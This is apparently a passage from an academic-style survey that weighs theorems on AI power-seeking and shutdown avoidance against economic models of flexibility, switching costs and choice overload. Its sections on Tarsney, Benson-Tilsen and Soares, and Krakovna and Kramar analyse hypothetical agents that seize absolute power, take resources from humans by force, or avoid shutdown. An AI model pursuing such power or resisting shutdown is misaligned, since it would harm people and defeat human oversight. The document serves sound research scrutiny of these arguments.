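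Gallow mentions a milder form of opposition. Someone with more options than other people may attract resentment and competition, and can rationally count the damaged relationships as a drawback of having those options.

But one agent can have more power without another having less. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who all want the same toppings but are so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the pizza, since each could get any order by suggesting it. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way, and he leaves the exact conditions to future research.

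### Flexible plants and specialised plants

An agent that can do many things may do each of them less well, even when options are free, immediate and safe. George Stigler brought this trade-off into economics in a 1939 article on short-run production. He was interested in how the shape of a firm's cost curve affects its response to changes in demand. *The Mirage of Economic Efficiency* (2008), a blog post about Stigler's idea, illustrates it with a hypothetical nuclear power plant that makes electricity much more cheaply than other plants. Such a plant is less attractive if demand varies and changing its output is expensive.

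For example, a firm might choose between two plants with the following costs per unit.

| Plant | Making 60 units | Making 100 units | Making 140 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Flexible | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If demand is always 100, the specialised plant is cheaper. If demand is sometimes 60 or 140, each equally often, the flexible plant is cheaper when demand differs from 100 more than a third of the time.

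Both plants can make all three quantities, so counting what each can produce wouldn't distinguish them. If outcomes include costs, neither plant's menu contains the other's, because the flexible plant can't make 100 units at 1.0 each.

The same problem arises for an agent that can specialise. Suppose a specialist always succeeds at task a, while a generalist can attempt a, b or c but succeeds only 70 per cent of the time. Each goal assigns success at each task a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and failure is worth nothing. If the generalist never failed, it would be at least as good as the specialist for every goal and strictly better for two thirds of them. With a 70 per cent success rate, it is better for only 47 per cent. The theorems don't apply, because none of the generalist's options is a copy of "a for certain".

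An agent that has specialised can sometimes switch, but switching may be expensive. This gives people a reason to hold money, which Jones and Ostroy explain by the value of flexibility. Suppose someone can hold either cash, which earns nothing, or a property that earns 5 a year and costs 8 to sell. They may get the chance to make an investment worth 20, for which they would need the money. They could make the investment either way, but if they held the property they would first have to pay 8 to sell it, which would still be worthwhile. Holding cash saves the 8 but gives up the 5, so it is better only if the probability of getting the chance is above 62.5 per cent. If selling cost 16, a probability above 31.25 per cent would be enough.

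Even small switching costs can matter a great deal. *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (Abel and Eberly, 1996) studies firms that buy capital at one price and can resell it only at a lower one. When the gap is small, a firm's cost of using capital is still closer to that of a firm that can never resell than to that of a firm that can resell without loss. In the power-seeking theorems, by contrast, an agent that can reverse a step loses only time by doing so, and a patient agent's POWER hardly changes.

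According to Chang's *Product Switching Cost and Strategic Flexibility*, three things decide whether competing firms adopt flexible production: switching costs, the extra cost of flexible equipment, and how precisely the firms know what consumers want before choosing. A firm that knew exactly what consumers wanted, and expected this not to change, would have no reason to pay extra for flexible equipment. An agent that knows its reward function is in a similar position if nothing else about its future is uncertain.

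### Useful to have and rational to pursue

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes whether something would help an agent from whether the agent is likely to pursue it, but he puts more weight on what the agent would have to give up to get it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take to make it, and he would probably fail. So money can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know what the pursuit would require, what its risks are, and what else the agent could do.

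Gallow thinks that people who say an AI system "will be incentivised" to seek power slide between two claims, that power would be useful to the system and that the system will seek it. The first claim is easy to defend, but a prediction requires the second. Power, defined as the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, is of course useful. But so are cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to be especially interested in either.

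A common reply is that a superintelligent agent would acquire resources and technology at a much lower cost than we do. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so claiming that its costs will be low assumes something about its desires. If intelligence places no limits on what an agent wants, we can't assume without evidence that its costs will be low.

His answer works better for some costs than for others. Whether a delay is a cost depends on the goal, because an agent that cares only about the final result loses nothing by waiting. But energy that an agent uses on one job isn't available for another, whatever its goal. If a more capable agent needs less energy for the same job, it has more left for any goal that energy can serve, so capability can lower some costs regardless of what the agent wants. Whether the remaining cost is worth bearing still depends on the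 goal and on what the agent already has.

Gallow's own model has trouble with burdens that most agents would dislike, too. It assumes that every way the world could go has the same expected value, so a life that includes the years of effort needed to become rich is on average as good for Sia as one without them, though Sia might hate those years. Sia's bias towards choices that allow more choices later depends on this assumption, and it would weaken or disappear if most agents disliked the effort.

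### What absolute power is worth

Tarsney argues that costs matter less when the power to be gained is large enough. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goal. Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small differences to expected utility. Such agents might therefore accept large costs or risks to get it.

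How large a risk an agent should take to gain power depends on what it would have otherwise. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.8 in its present position and 0.9 in a more powerful one, and a failed attempt would leave it with 0.1. It should make the attempt only if the chance of failure is below 12.5 per cent. If success would bring absolute power and a utility of 1, it should accept a chance of failure of up to about 22 per cent. In general, an agent should never give up more utility for absolute power than the difference between its best outcome and what it expects without that power.

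Tarsney's easily pleased and hard-to-please agents show how much this difference can vary. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, all equally likely if the agent doesn't seek power. If it does seek power, it either gains absolute power or ends up with an outcome worth 0.

| Agent | Expected utility without seeking power | Most it would give up for absolute power | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
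| Likes nine of the ten outcomes | 0.9 | 0.1 | More than 90% |
| Likes one of the ten outcomes | 0.1 | 0.9 | More than 10% |

Both agents want absolute power if they give up nothing to get it. If they have to give up a realistic amount, only the second may be willing, and a distribution that favours no outcome in advance doesn't determine which kind of agent is more common. How much they give up also depends on what happens if the attempt fails. If failure leaves the agent no worse off than before, any chance of success is enough for both to try.

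Tarsney accepts limits of this kind. He expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless the downsides are very large or their prospects are already very good. If future AI agents instead live in a world of many competing powers, as people do now, then seeking power will usually bring great risks and rule out some attractive alternatives, such as "a quiet, carefree, private life". Knowing that power is useful would then be relatively little help in predicting what they will do.

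His argument therefore allows for costs but doesn't estimate them. He says it would be most interesting to calculate how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and it would lose a lot by failing. The hard part is justifying assumptions about the agent's probable goals and the costs it would face. He adds that an exact figure may not be needed, since even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be reason enough to worry.

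### A theorem that keeps track of resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model resources explicitly. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. The resources an agent assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. This lets them ask whether an agent will interfere with a region it doesn't care about, such as the one where people live.

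Their main concept is a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that may need some resources to carry out but has no permanent cost, and that produces something new. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with. They prove three theorems about an agent that follows the best available strategy:

- If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there uses only resources that some optimal strategy leaves spare, then at least one optimal strategy produces resources in that region.
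- If the new resources also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, then every optimal strategy produces resources in that region.
- The second conclusion still holds if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

For example, if the region's resources would raise utility elsewhere by 5, and the region's own state can change utility by at most 3, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. If the state could change utility by 6, the theorem would not apply.

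These theorems apply to any goal that meets their conditions. They don't count goals or rearrange rewards, as the results of Turner and colleagues do, so a cost that every agent shares can stay fixed. But the definition of a cheap lunch excludes most such costs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate it with solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make and later return that energy. Their formal definition is stricter, and requires every action in the plan to leave the agent with all the resources it put in. A plan to spend energy on a panel today and recover it over the next year doesn't meet that requirement.

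The model also leaves out delay and anything the agent goes without in the meantime, because only the final state has value. It leaves out the risk that an attempt fails by chance, because each action's result is certain.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an example called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. The agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1 in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to change a 0 to a 1. Suppose the agent doesn't care about a region with four bits, and there are plenty of 0s elsewhere. Burning those four bits gives the agent enough energy for four changes, so every optimal strategy burns at least three of them. If the region had a million bits, the agent would burn nearly all of them, although it can burn only one per step.

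An entry cost changes the result. If entering the region took three unrecoverable units of energy, burning all four bits would leave a net gain of one. With three bits the agent would break even, and with two it would do better to stay out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this reasoning. They write that anyone who claims a powerful AI system with no preferences about people would ignore them must argue that the resources in the human region are not worth the cost of acquiring them. Pointing to larger resources in space isn't enough, because the agent could take both.

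They find such an argument implausible because the Earth's surface is rich in energy. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it store about 100 million joules. They add that people already extract a surplus from the biosphere quite easily.

But unlike people, an AI system might have to overcome the resistance of everyone on Earth to do so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that an agent will trade and cooperate with people as long as it gains more that way than by taking resources by force. They expect an agent much more powerful than humanity as a whole to gain more by force. They give energy figures for what such an agent could gain, but don't estimate what a weaker agent would have to give up or risk to become that powerful.

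## Agents that are bounded or trained

The agents in most of the theorems so far always find the best plan for their goal. Real systems consider a limited number of plans, make mistakes, and get whatever goals they have from training. Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies and expected later work to extend them to learned policies. The result that most goals lead an agent towards larger sets of options does hold for many imperfect agents, but it holds so widely because it depends very little on why an agent chooses as it does.

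### Retargetable decision procedures

Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes a parameter, usually a utility function, and then chooses among outcomes, perhaps at random. Divide the outcomes into two sets, A and B, and write f(A | θ) for the probability that the procedure chooses something from A when the parameter is θ. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that

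f(A | θ) > f(B | θ) always implies f(B | φθ) > f(A | φθ).

In other words, one fixed rearrangement of the parameter redirects the procedure to B whenever it used to favour A.

This condition is enough to guarantee that at least as many settings in each orbit favour B as favour A, by the same pairing as in the swapping argument for optimal policies. If n rearrangements each redirect the procedure and never lead to the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

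In the Pac-Man example, A is death and B contains the cherry and the apple. An agent that maximises utility is retargetable in two ways, since we can swap death's utility with that of either fruit. An agent that minimises utility is also retargetable, because the worst outcome is a fruit in four of the six possible orderings of the three utilities. Turner and Tadepalli also count as retargetable a procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1, although it has no goal and no use for options. An agent that chooses death whatever its parameter is not retargetable.

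Satisficers, a more realistic case, accept anything that is good enough, so they might seem less inclined to seek power than maximisers. Turner and Tadepalli's version picks at random among the outcomes whose utility reaches a threshold. If the outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, its choices depend on the threshold as follows.

| Threshold | Orders in which a fruit is likelier | Orders in which death is likelier | Average chance of a fruit |
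|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | None | 2/3 |
| 0 | 6 of 6 | None | 2/3 |

At a threshold of 3, one third of the orders favour the fruits and the other two thirds are ties. Turner and Tadepalli mistakenly write that two thirds favour the fruits, but the theorem still holds because no order favours death.

The satisficer meets the condition because its choice depends only on utilities. If we swap the utilities of death and the cherry, their probabilities swap too. If death was likelier than both fruits together before the swap, the fruits are likelier after it, because the cherry now has death's old probability and death has the cherry's. The same argument works for the apple. Turner and Tadepalli extend it to every procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided that B contains n relabelled copies of A and the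 swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. This covers agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and "Boltzmann-rational" agents, which choose better options more often but not always.

Many bounded agents do not choose this way, because they come across some options before others. Suppose the player considers death first, since it is only one step away, and takes the first outcome worth at least 3. Death meets that threshold in four of the six orders, so the player now dies in those four. If death is worth 10 and the cherry 5, the player still chooses death after the two values are swapped, because 5 is also enough. A satisficer that searches nearby options first can therefore have the opposite tendency to one that surveys every outcome.

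### Finding the way out of the first room

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. They present an argument about the game and don't train any agents.

The player starts with five possible actions, one of which is climbing down. If an agent is rewarded for the action itself, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other four actions as favour climbing down. If those four actions were all fatal, most agents rewarded for the action itself would die, while most agents rewarded for where they end up would climb down and live.

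In the main argument, each reward function assigns a reward to the screen the player sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, because those screens can show other rooms, scores and collections of items. If leaving made a hundred times as many screens possible as staying, at least a hundred times as many reward functions would lead a reward-maximising agent to leave as to stay.

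A learning algorithm has to discover those screens first. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too little to get out of the first room, so rewards placed elsewhere never affect what it learns, and it can't be retargeted away from the room. Turner and Tadepalli then imagine a better algorithm that can explore three more rooms and receives a fixed reward for each item it holds. It can get a key in the first room and a sword outside. They reason that if it stays, the reward for the key must be larger than the reward for the sword, so swapping the two rewards will draw it out. But an agent that found the best collection of items would leave in any case, since it could have both. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which explores much more effectively, to be more retargetable still.

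Poor exploration thus makes power-seeking less likely in this model, but this effect weakens as algorithms improve. Turner and Tadepalli think the same will happen outside games, because a training method is useful only if developers can direct it to many tasks. They therefore predict that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking agents for most reward functions. This assumes that different training rewards give agents correspondingly different goals, which they describe as speculation.

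### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, explicitly include training in the theorem. They assume that an agent learns some reward function, not necessarily the one its developers used, and behaves optimally for that function during training. The training-compatible goal set consists of all the reward functions for which that behaviour is optimal.

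One example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent earned a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the training equally well. When researchers later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar next suppose that a trained agent arrives in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. None of the states it can reach from there, including shutdown, appeared in training. We can therefore swap the rewards of these states without changing whether a goal fits the training.

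Let r₀ be the reward for shutdown, which the agent collects once. Let r be the reward of a state that the agent can revisit, and V the discounted number of visits it can make there. If shutdown is optimal, r₀ must be at least V × r. For a high enough discount factor, V is greater than 1, so r₀ is larger than r. If we swap the two rewards, revisiting the other state is worth V × r₀ and shutdown is worth r, so shutdown is no longer optimal. With n states that the agent can revisit in this way, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90 per cent when n is nine.

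This result arises partly because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Suppose its only alternative is to stay in one state for ever, and both rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. At a discount rate of 0.9, staying is worth ten times its reward, so shutdown is optimal for only 5 per cent of reward functions. If the agent kept collecting the shutdown reward, as in Turner and colleagues' model, shutdown would be optimal for half of them. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative. If both rewards ranged from −1 to 0, shutdown would be optimal 95 per cent of the time, because it would end the losses.

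The other important assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. Under a random draw, the rewards of unfamiliar states can be unrelated to what the agent valued before. The CoinRun agent doesn't fit this assumption, because it took a recognisable goal into the new levels, although the goal was the wrong one. If an agent values features such as "the end of the level", we can't swap the rewards of individual states freely, because states with the same features must have the same reward. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among their simplifying assumptions and ask for research on how likely these are to hold.

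Turner has since rejected this kind of inference altogether. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner 2024) gives the example of a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible sums. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 sums give wrong answers to most of the others, yet the network could also do sums it had not seen. Anyone who assumed that training picks at random from the functions that fit the data would have expected the network to fail. To predict what a network will learn, we need to know which functions training favours, and we can't find that out by counting the functions that fit.

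The essay mainly addresses the claim that trained systems will scheme against their developers, but Turner names both of his power-seeking papers as examples of irrelevant counting arguments. He regrets that the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward led him to spend thousands of hours on such theorems. In the methods developers now use, he explains, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network. He still worries about people turning AI models into agents and giving them large projects. His objection removes one reason to expect power-seeking, but it doesn't show that training favours goals that need few options.

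Thorstad expects many of his objections to apply to the later theorems too, and he offers some evidence about what training favours. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This suggests that the model had learned more about human values than the literal instruction contained. It is weaker evidence of how the model would act with real resources, since the question was hypothetical.

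### Needs the agent cannot foresee

Limited computation can also give an agent with a fixed goal the kind of uncertainty that Kreps studied. Suppose a program's only goal is to prove a certain theorem. With unlimited computation, it would know which results the proof required. A real program has to find out as it works, so it has reason to keep a whole library of earlier results available. In the three-prize example, an agent that can't yet work out which prize best serves its goal is in the same position as Kreps's person, so {b, c} is worth 2.67 to it.

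Sometimes an agent can't list the things it might need, because it hasn't thought of some of the events that could happen. Economists call these events unforeseen contingencies, and *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (Kreps 1992) studies how agents choose when they may arise. They differ from events that someone has considered and judged impossible. Merely mentioning that an unforeseen event might or might not happen can change a person's decision. Nehring interprets the preference for flexibility as a sign that people anticipate unforeseen contingencies.

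For example, a robot might choose between two toolkits before it knows its next job. It can list two possible jobs, each with a probability of 40 per cent, which leaves 20 per cent for something it hasn't thought of. The specialised kit always works for the listed jobs and never for any others. The general kit works 90 per cent of the time for the listed jobs and 70 per cent of the time for any others.

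| What the robot believes | Success with the specialised kit | Success with the general kit |
|---|---|---|
| The list is complete | 100% | 90% |
| There is a 20% chance of some other job | 80% | 86% |

The general kit is better whenever the chance of an unlisted job is above 12.5 per cent, but the robot will choose it for this reason only if it realises that its list may be incomplete. Otherwise, its limited imagination makes it undervalue options, as with the diner who never expects to want chicken.

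### When fewer options are better

More options can also mean more to think about. Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, describe a person who will eat at either a seafood restaurant or a steakhouse, depending on a coin toss. If working out what they want takes effort, they would rather choose a dish after the toss than choose one for each restaurant in advance, because choosing in advance means thinking about a menu they might never use.

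In this model, people are unsure of their tastes and decide how much to think before they choose. The value of a menu is

V = the highest attainable value of (average worth of the chosen item − cost of thinking),

where the person picks the way of thinking that makes the difference as large as possible. If finding out which of b and c is better costs 0.8, the menu {b, c} is worth 2.67 − 0.8 = 1.87 with thinking and 2 without, so its value is 2. An entry fee of 0.8 would have reduced the value to 1.87, but nobody has to pay for thinking they don't do. Ergin and Sarver conclude that costly thinking alone never makes a larger menu worse, because people can ignore the extra options.

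Ortoleva (2008), in *The Price of Flexibility*, allows for people who can't ignore extra options. A customer is choosing among three phone companies, which offer 3, 6 and 40 plans, and each longer list includes everything on the shorter ones. The customer may prefer 6 plans to either 3 or 40, because choosing among 40 would be hard work. Ortoleva values a menu by the average worth of its best item minus a penalty for the effort of thinking about the menu. The penalty is zero for a menu with one item and can rise with the number of items.

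Suppose the plans' values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and examining a plan costs 0.01. The next table compares a customer who must examine every plan with one who can stop at any time and take the best plan examined so far.

| Plans | Average value of the best plan | Net value if the customer examines all | Net value if the customer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
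| 6 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

The first customer should choose the company with 6 plans, and the second should choose the one with 40. The second customer's best policy is a form of satisficing in which the burden of deliberation determines the threshold. The customer stops at the first plan worth at least 0.86, because looking at another would then gain less than 0.01 on average. A software agent that controls its own search is more like the second customer, so the burden of deliberation would limit how many options it examines without giving it a reason to discard the rest.

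Other motives can make a smaller menu better even if thinking is free. Ergin and Sarver mention temptation, which Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled in 2001, and regret, which Sarver studied in 2008. The dieter from the earlier example may be able to resist steak, but if the effort subtracts 0.3, adding steak to the menu lowers the menu's value from 1 to 0.7. Regret requires a comparison with something the person could have had. Suppose b and c are worth 3 and 1 in an unknown order, and the person must choose before learning which is which. A menu with only one of them is worth 2 on average. With both, the person picks the wrong one half the time and gets 2 less than the other would have given. If regret subtracts 0.25 for each unit of that shortfall, the larger menu is worth only 1.75.

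AI systems make mistakes, though they may have nothing like temptation or regret. A Boltzmann-rational agent with its level of randomness set to 1 chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of the option's value. If its only option is worth 2, it gets 2. If we add an option worth 0, it chooses that option about 12 per cent of the time and gets only 1.76 on average. An agent that foresaw this would want the bad option removed. The retargetability theorem still applies to Boltzmann-rational agents, which are more likely to pick something from a larger set partly because it has more options to pick by mistake.

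Experiments suggest that some people will give up a lot of value to avoid choosing from a long list. Ortoleva reports that Salgado (2006) offered subjects a choice among 50 lotteries, or among 5 of those lotteries that a computer would pick at random. Subjects had to decide between the lists before seeing which 5 it picked. The shorter list was chosen by 48 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent of subjects whose full list had 25 lotteries. If the lotteries' values were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of 50 would be worth 0.98 on average and the best of 5 would be worth 0.83, so nearly half the subjects would have given up an average of 0.15 to avoid the full list. Fear of regret probably doesn't explain this, because the results were much the same whether or not subjects knew they would later learn which lottery had been best.

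In a shop experiment that Ortoleva also describes, 30 per cent of customers who stopped at a display of 6 jams bought one, compared with 3 per cent at a display of 24. The customers might have taken the small range as a sign that somebody had selected the best jams. Salgado's subjects had no reason to think this, since the computer chose at random.

### Testing agents with random goals

Researchers have also computed POWER for simulated agents in grids and mazes. They gave each cell an independent reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and found the best policy for each set of rewards. On a three-by-three grid, an agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell, so it has three choices in a corner, four at the middle of an edge and five in the centre. For an agent that cares only about the next step, POWER is therefore 0.75, 0.80 and 0.83 respectively. A very patient agent has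 a POWER of about 0.9 everywhere, because it can reach all nine cells and stay in the best one.

In larger mazes, agents with a discount rate of 0.01 had the most POWER at junctions throughout the maze. At 0.99, they had the most in a few cells near the centre. In further experiments, two agents, representing a human and a more capable AI, shared an environment. On average, they competed for useful positions even when their final goals did not conflict. This gives some support to the conjecture that power-seeking harms other agents, though only for goals drawn at random.

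These simulations provide little evidence about trained systems, because the researchers chose the distribution of goals and computed the best policies directly. They also leave out most of the drawbacks of keeping options open. Moving takes time, which matters to an impatient agent, but there is no added penalty for reaching a junction or considering more routes.

An experiment could charge trained agents a fee for going to the position with more options and raise it until they stopped going there. In the three-prize example, agents that are unsure of their goal should all stop choosing {b, c} once the fee passes 0.67, whereas agents that know their goals should stop in two groups, some at a fee of 1 and the rest at 2. How demand falls as the fee rises would therefore help show whether agents want options because they are uncertain or because they already know which one they will use.
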